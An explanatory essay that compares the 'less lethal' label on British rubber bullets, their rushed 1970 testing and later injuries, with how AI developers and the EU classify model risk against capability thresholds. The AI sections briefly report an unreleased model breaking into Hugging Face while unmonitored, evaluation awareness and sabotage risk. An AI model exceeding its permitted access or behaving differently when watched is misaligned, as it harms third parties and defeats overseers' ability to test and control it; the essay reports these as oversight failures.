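# Safety labels given before adequate testing: rubber bullets and AI systems

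## What "less lethal" claims, and what an AI safety classification claims

The rubber bullet was a baton round, a large, blunt projectile meant to strike a person without penetrating the body. Britain's Ministry of Defence developed it for riot control in Northern Ireland during the Troubles, the conflict there from the late 1960s to 1998. The British Army introduced it in July 1970 as an alternative to rifle fire. Officially called the "Round, Anti-Riot, 1.5in Baton", it left the gun at about 60 metres per second and carried about 100 metres. The Army meant soldiers to fire it at rioters' legs, or at the ground in front of them so that the bounce slowed it before it hit. Soldiers fired about 55,000 rubber bullets before plastic bullets, another kind of baton round, replaced them in 1975.

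Police forces, armies and manufacturers call weapons such as rubber bullets "less lethal". The phrase is a safety label, and most of the people who rely on it never see the evidence behind it. AI developers now issue similar labels. They put a model in a risk category, which determines what safeguards the model needs and who may use it. Such a judgement is a safety classification, whether a company or a public authority makes it. It helps to know what either sort of label claims before asking whether the evidence for it is good enough, and the everyday wording is a poor guide to that.

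### Non-lethal, less than lethal, less lethal

Read literally, "non-lethal" means that a weapon does not kill, but the best-known official definition is much weaker. In a 1996 directive, the US Department of Defense applied the term to weapons designed and mainly used to incapacitate people or equipment while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. The Department stated explicitly that such weapons need not have a zero probability of killing anyone.

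"Less than lethal" seems to have no equally authoritative definition. To an ordinary listener, it suggests that the weapon may injure people but won't kill them.

"Less lethal" is a more careful phrase than "non-lethal" because it claims only that a weapon kills less often than the one it replaces. The definitions in use, however, don't really make that comparison. Rezende-Neto, Silva and colleagues (2009), in *Penetrating injury to the chest by an attenuated energy projectile*, describe less-lethal weapons as "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate personnel, while minimizing fatalities". This is a working definition from a surgical case report, not an official one, but it is close to the Pentagon's wording for *non-lethal* weapons, so the two labels have nearly the same definition despite their different plain meanings. The definition describes intentions and includes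 no number or comparison, so a weapon could satisfy it and still kill fairly often, provided its designers had tried to keep deaths down.

The patient in that case report was a 24-year-old man shot in the chest from less than three metres with an attenuated energy projectile, a newer round with a soft head designed to spread the impact. Surgeons removed the 19-gram projectile from inside his lung.

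### Absolute, comparative and threshold claims

The claim that a weapon does not kill is absolute, so a single death refutes it, and it can't be proved by test firings, however many are harmless. The closest thing to proof would be a physical argument, for example that the projectile carries too little energy to seriously injure anyone, anywhere on the body, at any range. That argument is hard to make for a projectile heavy and fast enough to stop a rioter.

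"This weapon kills less often than a rifle" is a comparative claim, so it can be true even if the weapon sometimes kills. Supporting it requires two death rates, counted in the same way and under similar conditions, and a named baseline, meaning what soldiers would otherwise have used. Published death rates for baton rounds show how easily such comparisons go wrong. Rezende-Neto and colleagues report about one death for every 18,000 rubber bullets fired and about one for every 4,000 plastic bullets. On these figures, plastic bullets killed about four and a half times as often per shot, yet the same paragraph describes them as more accurate and less wounding. Perhaps the assessments of wounding missed something, or perhaps people fired the two rounds in different circumstances. The ratio of deaths to rounds fired cannot settle which explanation is right, and it leaves out how many rounds hit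 anybody. The surgeons also warn that the figures may mislead because the projectiles used around the world vary so much.

A threshold claim is that the product has not reached a defined level at which stronger precautions become necessary. It needs a clear threshold, a measurement that would detect when the product crosses it, and some idea of how far below it the product is. Baton rounds have a rough threshold for penetration. Ballistic studies suggest that a projectile must deliver more than about 0.1 joules per square millimetre to break the skin and cause internal injury, and manufacturers adjust mass, speed and width to make that less likely. But a round can also kill without penetrating, so a certification that it is non-penetrating can be correct even in a case where someone dies. In one case that Rezende-Neto and colleagues collected, a plastic round struck a woman at about 74 metres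 per second. It broke ribs and tore her lung and heart, killing her without entering her chest.

AI safety classifications mostly state whether a model has reached a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, describes these thresholds as levels at which particular AI capabilities would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. It is harder to show that a model is below a threshold than above it. A single working cyberattack shows that a model can design one, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly, allowed too few attempts or withheld a useful tool. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and a claim that a model is below a threshold is only as strong as the elicitation behind it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic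 techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that the risk of having substantially underrated its models was low.

### How AI developers and the European Union classify systems now

METR counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most here, because these companies build the strongest public models.

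Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a *novel* weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that their sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe. The fourth covers systems that automate research, though for now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research.

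Whether a model crosses that research threshold can depend heavily on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. "Dramatically" means doubling the rate, so that two years of progress happen in one. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year. Effective scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two, so an 81-fold gain in a single year would count as doubling. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would *not* be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but the overall pace stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. Its reason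 is that the threshold should mark the onset of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. That is defensible, but it means that a model could do an enormous share of AI research without crossing the threshold.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the full definition of Critical for cybersecurity. The model must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

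Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, follows the same pattern. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without additional safeguards could pose severe risks. In April 2026 the company added a second set, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The EU AI Act of 2024, which is law, classifies AI systems mainly by what they are for. It bans some uses outright and treats others, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people's credit, as high-risk, whatever tests of the particular product have shown. A provider who thinks that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk can claim an exemption in some cases, but must document the reasons. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, fall under separate rules. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25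 computing operations. A developer who wants an exception must make the case for it, and the European Commission decides. Computing operations are a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can count them before any safety test is finished. To meet the Act's requirements, OpenAI keeps a further document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

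Under the company policies, company insiders make the decisions. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally hear about it afterwards. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and withholds important information from the public. At OpenAI, according to its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". An outside review of its policy, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed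 the tracked levels but called the new governance section thin and concluded that the scheme still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The evidence combines test results with judgement, and the share of judgement has grown. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024, reasoning that predefined tests might miss new risks and that its best tests kept changing. It now asks for an argument that draws on all the available evidence. Google DeepMind starts with evaluations meant to give early warning, then makes a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. This approach is reasonable because a fixed test is useless once a model has outgrown it, but outsiders will find an argument much harder to check than a score.

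Anthropic's policy used to attach the firmest consequences to a classification. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

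OpenAI's Critical classification sets a requirement for safeguards and does not by itself mean that a model is too dangerous to release. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. As a precaution, it treated Astra as Critical and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further evaluations had persuaded the company that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that a limited set of organisations would get access first and paying customers within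 days, while the strongest cyber capabilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed.

Underestimating a model also has consequences. During testing, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI adds that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations on all its more capable models, which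 uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also says it will revise the Preparedness Framework.

### What "below the threshold" leaves open

A model can be below one threshold and well above another. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model falls short of the higher, novel-weapons threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts. In the same paragraph, Anthropic stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to synthesise a *known* weapon. The label "below the novel-weapons threshold" is accurate, but it does not mean the model is safe.

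To their credit, developers often say so themselves. Anthropic added that it held the judgement "with some uncertainty". In the same document, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less sure. Seven months earlier, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than it liked. It sensibly wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, which its policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold.

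Announcements for customers are less careful. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as a model that the company had "made safe for general use". Two paragraphs later it says that releasing a model this capable "comes with risks". Most readers will take the first phrase as an absolute claim. Anthropic had evidence for a narrower one, that it judged the remaining risk acceptable with safeguards in place. Those safeguards pass certain queries to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

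The label "safe for general use" describes a model together with its filters and rules of access, much as "less lethal" describes a round together with rules about range and aim. In November, Anthropic was still selling the same underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser restrictions and organisations must apply to use it. Rezende-Neto and colleagues mention rules that call for firing rubber bullets from more than 40 metres and aiming at the thigh or lower abdomen, so "less lethal" does not describe the same round fired at the chest from three metres.

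AI policy also includes comparative claims. Anthropic allows for what it calls marginal risk analysis, in which it argues that its own models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other developers' models unavoidably pose. Like "less lethal", this can be true of something that is dangerous in itself. Anthropic seems aware of this problem. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small, and if the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the baseline, and Anthropic itself chooses the competitors and assesses them.

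### Three ways a label can fail

A safety label can be wrong because someone lied or miscounted, but the cause is usually more mundane. Three such causes recur with both weapons and AI.

1. The test was too short. Rare harms need many trials to show up and slow harms need time. Ministry of Defence papers from 1977, which became public in 2013, record that the makers of the rubber bullet had tested it in less time than was ideal. For an AI model the missing time may be the extra week in which a tester would have found the prompt that works.

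2. The test was unlike real use. More testing of the same kind does not help here. A thousand shots at the legs of a target 40 metres away would reveal little about one shot at a face across a street. AI has a version of this problem that no projectile ever had, evaluation awareness: a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Anthropic lists the possibility that this is more prevalent than it believes among the limitations in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

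3. Someone knew of a risk and left it off the label. In this case the testing may have been perfectly good. The same 1977 papers acknowledged that rubber bullets could kill, which the Ministry had not made plain to the public.

The three faults are worth distinguishing mainly because their remedies differ. A test that was too short needs more time or a more tentative label, an unrealistic test needs to be replaced with a different one, and an omission needs to be disclosed. Omissions are the hardest to detect from outside, because a label that leaves something out looks the same as a complete one. AI developers also have a legitimate reason to withhold some of what they know, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one. To address this, Anthropic acknowledges each redaction, usually with a brief reason, and shows the unredacted Risk Report to at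 least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version is misleading.

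## How the rubber bullet was tested before July 1970

Officials wrote the 1977 papers while preparing for a court case, seven years after the decision they describe. The best source on the tests is Alan Hepper, an engineer at the Ministry of Defence's laboratory at Porton Down in Wiltshire, who reviewed the surviving files and gave evidence at several inquests into deaths during the Troubles. Hepper joined the laboratory in 1988, so he was interpreting other people's documents. But his evidence is easier to believe because much of it was awkward for the ministry that employed him.

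### A gap between gas and rifle fire

In early 1970, soldiers facing a riot in Northern Ireland had few options between CS gas, an irritant that affects everyone in the street, rioting or not, and their rifles. Army headquarters there asked for something in between. Hepper gave this account at the inquest into the death of Francis Rowntree, an 11-year-old whom a soldier shot with a rubber bullet in April 1972, as BBC News reported in *Francis Rowntree inquest*.

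*In the Matter of an Inquest into the Death of Thomas Friel* (Reel, 2024) gives more of the reasoning. Reel, a judge, sat as coroner at this later inquest. Friel, who was 21, suffered a fatal head injury in Derry in May 1973, on a night when soldiers were firing baton rounds at youths throwing stones. Hepper testified that public order had been getting worse, and that the round was meant to reduce the risk of rioters injuring soldiers and of soldiers shooting rioters. So the people who asked for the round were comparing it with the rifle.

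When the military found a gap of this kind, it issued a "staff requirement", which released money for research. The job went to the Chemical Defence Establishment, as the Porton Down laboratory was then called. This was a reasonable choice because the establishment was already looking at riot control, tested on animals, studied wounds with military and civilian doctors, and could do its own manufacturing.

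The Imperial War Museum's catalogue entry *Test Firings of Baton Rounds* describes a Porton film dated 22 July 1968, almost two years before the rubber bullet was approved. Someone off screen fires baton rounds at a metal box with a cluster of detonators on the front. Most of the hits have little visible effect, but one eventually sets off a detonator.

Reiter (2020), in *Killing Them Softly*, traces the general idea further back, to guns that police in Britain's eastern colonies used in the 19th century to fire what were basically broom handles at people's legs. Porton Down also tried a wooden round, but quickly decided it was far too dangerous and moved on to rubber. The Army never used the wooden round in Northern Ireland.

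### What the round was

The designers wanted the effect of a hard punch or a vigorous baton blow, delivered from a distance. They produced a solid rubber cylinder with a curved, pointed nose, weighing 150 grams and measuring 149 millimetres long and 37 millimetres across. Hepper gave the speed of the version soldiers were using by 1973 as about 73 metres per second, while other accounts give 60. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the round would have carried about 400 joules at 73 metres per second (½ × 0.150 × 73²), but only 270 at 60.

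The damage also depended on whether the round struck end-on or side-on. Spread over the full width of the round's front end, about 1,075 square millimetres, 400 joules comes to 0.37 joules per square millimetre, nearly four times the rough threshold of 0.1 for breaking the skin. Spread along the side of the round, the same energy comes to about 0.07, which is below the threshold. These are crude figures for a round that has only just left the gun, before it slows in flight, but they fit Porton Down's tests. Those showed that rounds tumbled in the air and often struck side-on, and that an end-on strike did rather more damage. Hepper agreed with the Rowntree family's barrister that an end-on strike became more likely within five or six metres.

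Tumbling therefore made the average hit milder, but presumably also made the bullet less accurate. A more stable round would fly straighter but also hit harder.

The round had to hurt a clothed adult at 30 or 40 metres, so it would do much worse to somebody closer, or to a head, and no amount of testing could have changed that. A ministry official wrote in a draft of May 1972, which Paper Trail's *The Killing of 11-Year-Old Francis Rowntree* reproduces, that any baton round that works at a given range "inevitably delivers a harder punch still at shorter range". Porton Down, quoted in a letter of December 1975, thought any round useful as a deterrent would have "far more energy than is necessary to produce severe injury or death" if it hit the wrong place. If that is right, the ministry could never have truthfully called a baton round non-lethal in the everyday sense, and testing could only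 have shown how often it would kill.

### Sheep, and a bounce that nobody seems to have measured

Colonel W. G. Johnston of the Royal Army Medical Corps carried out the medical tests at Porton Down in 1970. Most of what the government told Parliament about them came out in 1977, because an MP, Hugh Jenkins, kept asking. In January, according to Hansard (1977), Parliament's official record, a defence minister told him that the testers had fired at "relevant parts of the anatomy" of live sheep, which they had anaesthetised and did not allow to wake. Jenkins had also asked how many animals were used and at what ranges, but the minister said the number was not available and gave no ranges. In February another minister said the injuries varied from superficial bruising to "more serious effects" (Hansard, 1977). In March Jenkins asked whether those effects included fractured skulls, ruptured kidneys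 or fragmented livers, and the minister had nothing to add (Hansard, 1977).

The ministers also gave two reasons for the experiments. The stated purpose in January was to make sure that the rules for using the round kept the risk of injury down, and in February it was to help doctors treat injuries. Both could be true, but they call for different experiments. A surgeon can learn a lot from a few badly hurt animals, whereas working out how often a weapon will badly hurt people takes many more shots, from realistic distances and with realistic aim.

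At the Friel inquest Hepper said that testing of wounds and accuracy had been limited before July 1970 because the need was urgent. Reel quotes a description of the testing as "hurried work on relatively few animals" but doesn't say whose words they were. At the Rowntree inquest Hepper agreed that the testing had followed scientific principles but was limited, hurried and piecemeal. At a third inquest, into the death of Stephen Geddis, a ten-year-old whom a soldier hit with a plastic bullet in 1975, Hepper spoke of extensive testing in a short time, according to the coroner's findings on the Judiciary NI website. The accounts are compatible if Porton Down fired many rounds but used few sheep, though it is hard to be sure without the numbers.

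Suppose it had used ten times as many sheep. That would have answered only half the question. For any one round,

chance of a death = chance of hitting a vulnerable part of the body × chance that such a hit kills.

Shooting sheep at a chosen spot on a range helps researchers estimate how badly a round injures when it hits there. The chance of hitting that spot depends on the gun, the soldier, the distance and how the round flies, so a laboratory has to measure it by firing the weapon the way soldiers will fire it.

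Soldiers were normally supposed to bounce the round, but Hepper told the Geddis inquest that he had not come across any scientific test of how rubber or plastic rounds behaved after a bounce. However, a consultant surgeon based at Porton Down mentioned "preliminary trials" in a review that the Army's scientific adviser in Northern Ireland received in September 1972. The surgeon wrote that a bounced rubber round "invariably rose to about head height" by the time it reached the target, on a quite unpredictable path. The wooden round had not done this. The surgeon concluded that it was safer to fire the rubber round straight at the trunk.

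This is probably the most damaging fact about the test programme. "Preliminary" suggests the trials took place before the round entered service, although the extract gives no date. If they did, Porton Down had seen that firing the round in the recommended way sent it at people's heads, and the Army recommended it anyway.

According to the letter of December 1975, the decision to fire at the ground was made early, for "political and practical reasons". The practical reasons were that people thought the bounce would take enough energy out of the round to make it safe, even for a bystander, and would keep the round low. Testers could have checked both beliefs in a few days on a firing range. The rule may have been carried over from the wooden round, which seems to have stayed low, but that is a guess. The early decision is hard to reconcile with the minister's assurance that the purpose of the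 tests was to get the rules right.

Scientific papers of the time recognised that rubber bullets would mostly hit teenagers and young adults, but Hepper had seen no detailed research on what the bullets would do to young people or to women. A child is shorter than an adult, so a shot that would hit a man in the chest may hit a child in the head.

### Approval in 22 days, then two larger charges

On 11 June 1970 the director of the Chemical Defence Establishment at Porton Down forwarded a report on the rubber round and the army medical consultant's report. On 3 July the authorities approved the round for use in Northern Ireland. That left anyone outside Porton Down 22 days to read the reports, ask questions and send them back for more work. Some months after the approval, officials still described the round as "under development", and in December 1970 the scientific adviser in Northern Ireland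 was summarising research on rubber bullets of various sizes.

Supplies were so short at first that soldiers could not practise with the round before they went to Northern Ireland. Some of the first soldiers to fire it at people had no previous experience with it.

Over the next ten months the Army changed the round twice, adding propellant each time. Propellant is measured in grains of about 0.065 grams each.

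| Version | Propellant | Introduced | Reason, according to Hepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL2E1 | 35 grains | July 1970 | First version |
| XL2E2, later L2A1 | 45 grains | February 1971 | To improve the round's movement up the barrel |
| L2A2 | 55 grains | May 1971 | To make the round more consistent |

The last version had 57% more propellant than the first, but it did not necessarily hit 57% harder. Hepper said that the increase to 55 grains brought no appreciable increase in speed, and there is no reason to doubt that its aim was accuracy. Reel's summary of his evidence includes no similar statement about the earlier increase, from 35 grains to 45. The speed of 60 metres per second given in other accounts may belong to an early version, in which case the final round carried nearly 50% more energy than the one first approved. The figure could equally be a looser estimate.

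The evidence no longer matched the bullets in use. The medical report that preceded approval dates from June 1970, and the only version in service the following month was the 35-grain one. Soldiers fired 238 rounds in the rest of that year, according to Hansard, followed by 16,782 in 1971 and 23,363 in 1972. Hepper found no sign that anyone made either of the earlier versions after mid-1971, so most of the rubber bullets ever fired must have been of the third kind. The 238 rounds fired in 1970 also provided very little field experience on which to base a change.

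Porton Down continued testing while the round was in service, and Hepper said that this informed the guidance. A second film in the museum's catalogue, dated 7 May 1971, shows a man in a grey suit firing a baton gun, and rounds bouncing off a concrete wall above a metal canister that the cataloguer presumes was the target. Ministry files include notes from April and May 1971 on the merits of a bigger charge and a comparison of the 45- and 55-grain rounds. A new medical report to match the one from 1970 seems to be missing. It may exist, since the ministry listed only the documents it thought most relevant to a court case. But the same list includes a June 1972 report in which Porton Down's deputy director compared the new plastic round with the 35-grain rubber bullet, which is odd because that version had apparently been out of production for about a year.

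The ministry was more patient with the medium-range plastic round, and testing delayed its introduction. By then the Army had a baton round to use while it waited.

### What officials wrote in 1977

Richard Moore was ten when a soldier's rubber bullet blinded him in Derry in May 1972. He sued. On 27 January 1977, two weeks before the case was due to go to trial, an official called Fuller asked colleagues for their views in a Ministry of Defence minute titled *Northern Ireland Civil Litigation*. The ministry settled, and researchers from the Pat Finucane Centre, a human rights group, later found the papers in the National Archives.

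Fuller thought the ministry had a decent case over the shooting itself. In his account, youths were stoning a guard post, the soldiers had orders not to use CS gas because of how residents would react, and their only other weapon was the SLR, the Army's self-loading rifle. Moore has always said he was on his way home from school and had no part in the stoning. If Fuller's description is accurate, this was the kind of situation the round was meant for.

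The ministry's defence had two weak points. The soldier had fired directly, without a bounce, from about 15 metres, and Moore's lawyers might argue that the ministry had not taken enough care to establish the risk of serious injury, "particularly to the eyes". Fuller listed six documents relevant to this, starting with the June 1970 report, which he thought a court would probably insist on seeing above all. He noted that the ministry had won a number of rubber bullet cases, and that the other side had not asked about the tests in any of them. He asked whether disclosure would be so damaging that the ministry should settle "at almost any cost".

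Other papers in the file were blunter. *British government knew of dangerous deficiencies in use of rubber bullets* (The Irish Times) quotes one that described the main difficulty as doubt about whether the round was "suitable and safe" for use against rioters, rather than the shooting itself. *MoD knew rubber bullets could be lethal, records show* (Bowcott, 2013, *Guardian*) reports that another mentioned a "paucity of research" into the round's effects.

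According to the most important passage, the test papers would reveal that the tests took less time than was ideal because the Army needed a weapon quickly. They would also reveal that the round "could and did cause serious injuries" and that the ministry "was aware that it could be lethal". "These penalties were accepted" to give the Army something less lethal than the SLR "in the shortest possible time".

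Taken alone, the first point suggests an honest mistake: the ministry hurried and so didn't learn how dangerous the round was. The other three points rule that out, or nearly do. It is less clear when the ministry knew. The official was summarising documents from 1970 to 1972, and "did cause serious injuries" may well refer to injuries on the streets, so the ministry may have learned of the danger later too. But accepting a danger to get a weapon to the Army quickly only makes sense as a description of the original decision. The natural reading is that somebody in the ministry knew in July 1970 that the round could kill, and approved it.

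Bowcott goes further and reports that tests at Porton Down had demonstrated that the round was potentially fatal. That may be true, but the sentence does not give the source of the knowledge. People who had just rejected a wooden round as far too dangerous probably did not need tests on sheep to know that a rubber one might kill somebody.

According to Hepper's evidence, the early advice put the likelihood of serious injury from a rubber round at "very small". Later advice was that the Army must accept a risk of serious injury or death at ranges up to 50 metres. The early advice is consistent with the ministry knowing that the round could kill, because it could also have believed that deaths would be very rare. It had good grounds for the first belief, but only a few weeks of tests on a few sheep to support the second. When Jenkins asked in 1977 what death and injury rates the tests had predicted,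 the minister answered with figures that surgeons had collected *after* the round was in use. Asked again in March, the government said only that the risks could be reduced to "an acceptable level". Neither answer gave a rate calculated before July 1970, which suggests that nobody had calculated one.

The 1977 papers show two of the three faults, a test that was too short and a label that left out a known risk. The omission seems more serious, because officials had already accepted that the round might kill, and another month of testing at Porton Down would probably not have changed their decision. More time might have produced a death rate or a proper study of the bounce, and either would have led to better rules. The evidence for the third fault, a test unlike real use, comes mainly from Hepper and the Porton Down surgeon.

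A rubber baton is obviously less likely than a rifle bullet to kill someone it hits, and the ministry did not need long trials to establish that. If soldiers would otherwise have fired rifle bullets, approving a hastily tested round could have been the right decision. The ministry could still have told people that the round could kill.

### The words used in public

It is hard to establish what the Army and ministers told people about the rubber bullet's safety in 1970 and 1971. Its official name, "Round, Anti-Riot", describes its purpose and doesn't promise that it is safe. A 1970 Associated Press photograph, on Flashbak's *Northern Ireland Troubles*, shows an Army captain holding up the rubber bullet after its use in Belfast. The caption calls it the Army's "new anti riot weapon" and doesn't mention whether it is dangerous. The everyday name may have reassured people more than any statement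 did. Reiter argues that "rubber bullet" makes people imagine something bouncy, like a squash ball.

Bowcott writes that the ministry always categorised the round as non-lethal, and Reiter says that it deployed the round as non-lethal riot control. Both were writing more than forty years later, and neither quotes a minister from the period. They may well be right, but the evidence for an explicit "non-lethal" label in the first year comes from later accounts. The comparison with firearms is easier to document. Hansard (1976) records that in November 1976 a minister described both kinds of baton round as a protective measure for situations in which using them "makes it unnecessary to use firearms".

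The Army was more cautious in the 1971 edition of its *Land Operations Manual*, which stated that baton rounds would not be acceptable for use against women and children. That is hard to reconcile with sending the weapon where the scientists expected many targets to be teenagers.

In July 1971 an MP, Miss Devlin, asked in Parliament when, where and in what numbers soldiers had fired rubber bullets at civilians. The minister answered that the information was "not readily available" (Hansard, 1971). By then the Army had increased the bullet's charge twice.

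David Steel, another MP, asked about the tests and got a fuller answer in August 1972. Hansard's *Rubber bullets* records the defence minister, Mr Kirk, replying that there had been "intensive tests" under medical supervision, and that experience since had shown their conclusions to be "entirely valid". "Intensive" is just about defensible if it means a lot of work in a short time, but few listeners would have guessed that it could describe hurried work on relatively few animals.

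Steel had also asked how the ministry had changed the round because of the injuries it caused. Kirk said that the specification had not changed as a result of injuries. This was probably literally true, since the Army had added propellant to improve accuracy. But anyone who heard it would have assumed that soldiers were still firing the round that Porton Down had tested in 1970. When another MP asked in June 1973 what the tests had found, the minister referred him to Kirk's answer and had nothing to add (Hansard, 1973).

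## Injuries and deaths once the rubber bullet was in use

Rubber bullets had already killed two people when the defence minister told Parliament in August 1972 that experience had confirmed the tests' conclusions. The figures for rounds fired come from Hansard (1998) and cover both the Army and the Royal Ulster Constabulary, Northern Ireland's police. The names come from The Irish News' *Eight children among 17 baton round dead* (2014), which attributes the other 14 deaths to plastic bullets.

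| Year | Rubber bullets fired | Deaths usually counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 238 | none |
| 1971 | 16,752 | none |
| 1972 | 23,363 | Francis Rowntree, 11 (April); Tobias Molloy, 18 (July) |
| 1973 | 12,724 | Thomas Friel, 21 (May) |
| 1974 | 2,612 | none |
| 1975 | 145 | none |
| Total | 55,834 | 3 |

(Hansard elsewhere gives 16,782 for 1971, but only 16,752 fits the total.)

Nobody on this list died in the first year and a half, when soldiers and police fired 16,990 rounds, but two people then died within three months.

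Use also grew far beyond 1970 levels. An officer who served in Derry in May 1973 later checked the logbooks and found about 500 baton rounds recorded for a single day, more than twice the total for all of Northern Ireland in the weapon's first six months.

### The surgeons' 90 patients

*Injuries caused by rubber bullets*, published in a surgical journal in 1975 by four doctors, Millar, Rutherford, Johnston and Malhotra, is the best medical evidence from the period. A minister was already quoting the surgeons' report in June 1973. The study describes 90 people who went to hospital after being hit, and compares the number of casualties with the 33,000 rounds fired in the same period. If firing was steady through 1972, the running total would have reached 33,000 in about September of that year.

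According to the minister's answer in Hansard (1973), 17 people had permanent disabilities or disfigurements, 23 others were admitted to hospital and 49 were outpatients. He also mentioned two deaths, which would bring the total to 91. The total is 90 only if one of the deaths was in the series and the other was outside it.

A later summary, Andrew's *Less Lethal Projectiles* (2003), an article for Australian military medics, wrongly counts both deaths among the 90 patients, which doubles the death rate in the series from 1.1% to 2.2%. Its outcomes also add up to only 86 people. It lists 62 patients with no lasting harm, which may be a misprint for 72, the number left after subtracting one death and 17 disabilities from 90.

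Andrew's account is still useful for the injuries themselves. Of these, 54% were to the head and neck, 26% to the chest and abdomen, and 20% to the limbs. Twenty-one patients had broken bones in the face or skull, 24 had injuries to an eye or the tissue around it, three had severe brain injuries and nine had chest injuries. Fourteen people lost some or all of their sight, four had facial disfigurements, three lost their sense of smell and one had a stiff finger. Some people must have had more than one of these 22 disabilities if the total of 17 disabled people is right. Most of the disabilities were partial or total blindness, the risk that worried the ministry's officials when Richard Moore sued.

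Two thirds of the patients were male, and 64% of the males were between 10 and 19. The youngest person hit was seven. One patient had brittle bone disease, which a soldier could not have seen from across a street.

The share of serious injuries among the 90 patients is probably too high to apply to everyone who was hit, because a ruptured eye needed hospital treatment while someone with a bruised thigh could go home. For the same reason, the hospital cases do not show that half of all rubber bullets hit people in the head. The minister himself warned that people hurt in riots do not necessarily attend hospital, and rioters had an obvious reason to stay away, so the 17 disabilities are a minimum for the period. Jack Crane, a former state pathologist who had treated baton round injuries as a junior doctor in Belfast, told the Friel inquest that rubber bullets hit quite a few people in the head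 but fractured relatively few skulls.

### What soldiers did with the round

Francis Rowntree was the first person killed by a rubber bullet. On 20 April 1972, near the Divis Flats in west Belfast, a soldier's rubber bullet fractured his skull, and he died two days later. Andrew gives the alleged range as two to three metres. The coroner, Brian Sherrard, ruled in 2017 that the soldier had used excessive force, according to BBC News' *Francis Rowntree killing 'not justified'*. Sherrard also found that the boy had been watching the disturbance and not taking part. In The Irish Times' *Killing of boy in Belfast with rubber bullet in 1972 ‘not justified’*, the family's solicitor says the coroner found that a weapon classified as "non-lethal" was lethal.

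A shot at a child from three metres was outside the Army's rules for normal use. The instructions issued in December 1972, which were in force when Thomas Friel died, set a minimum range of 20 metres unless someone's safety was seriously threatened. Soldiers could fire directly, without a bounce, only if the crowd threatened somebody and bouncing the round was impossible or had failed, and they then had to aim at the lower body.

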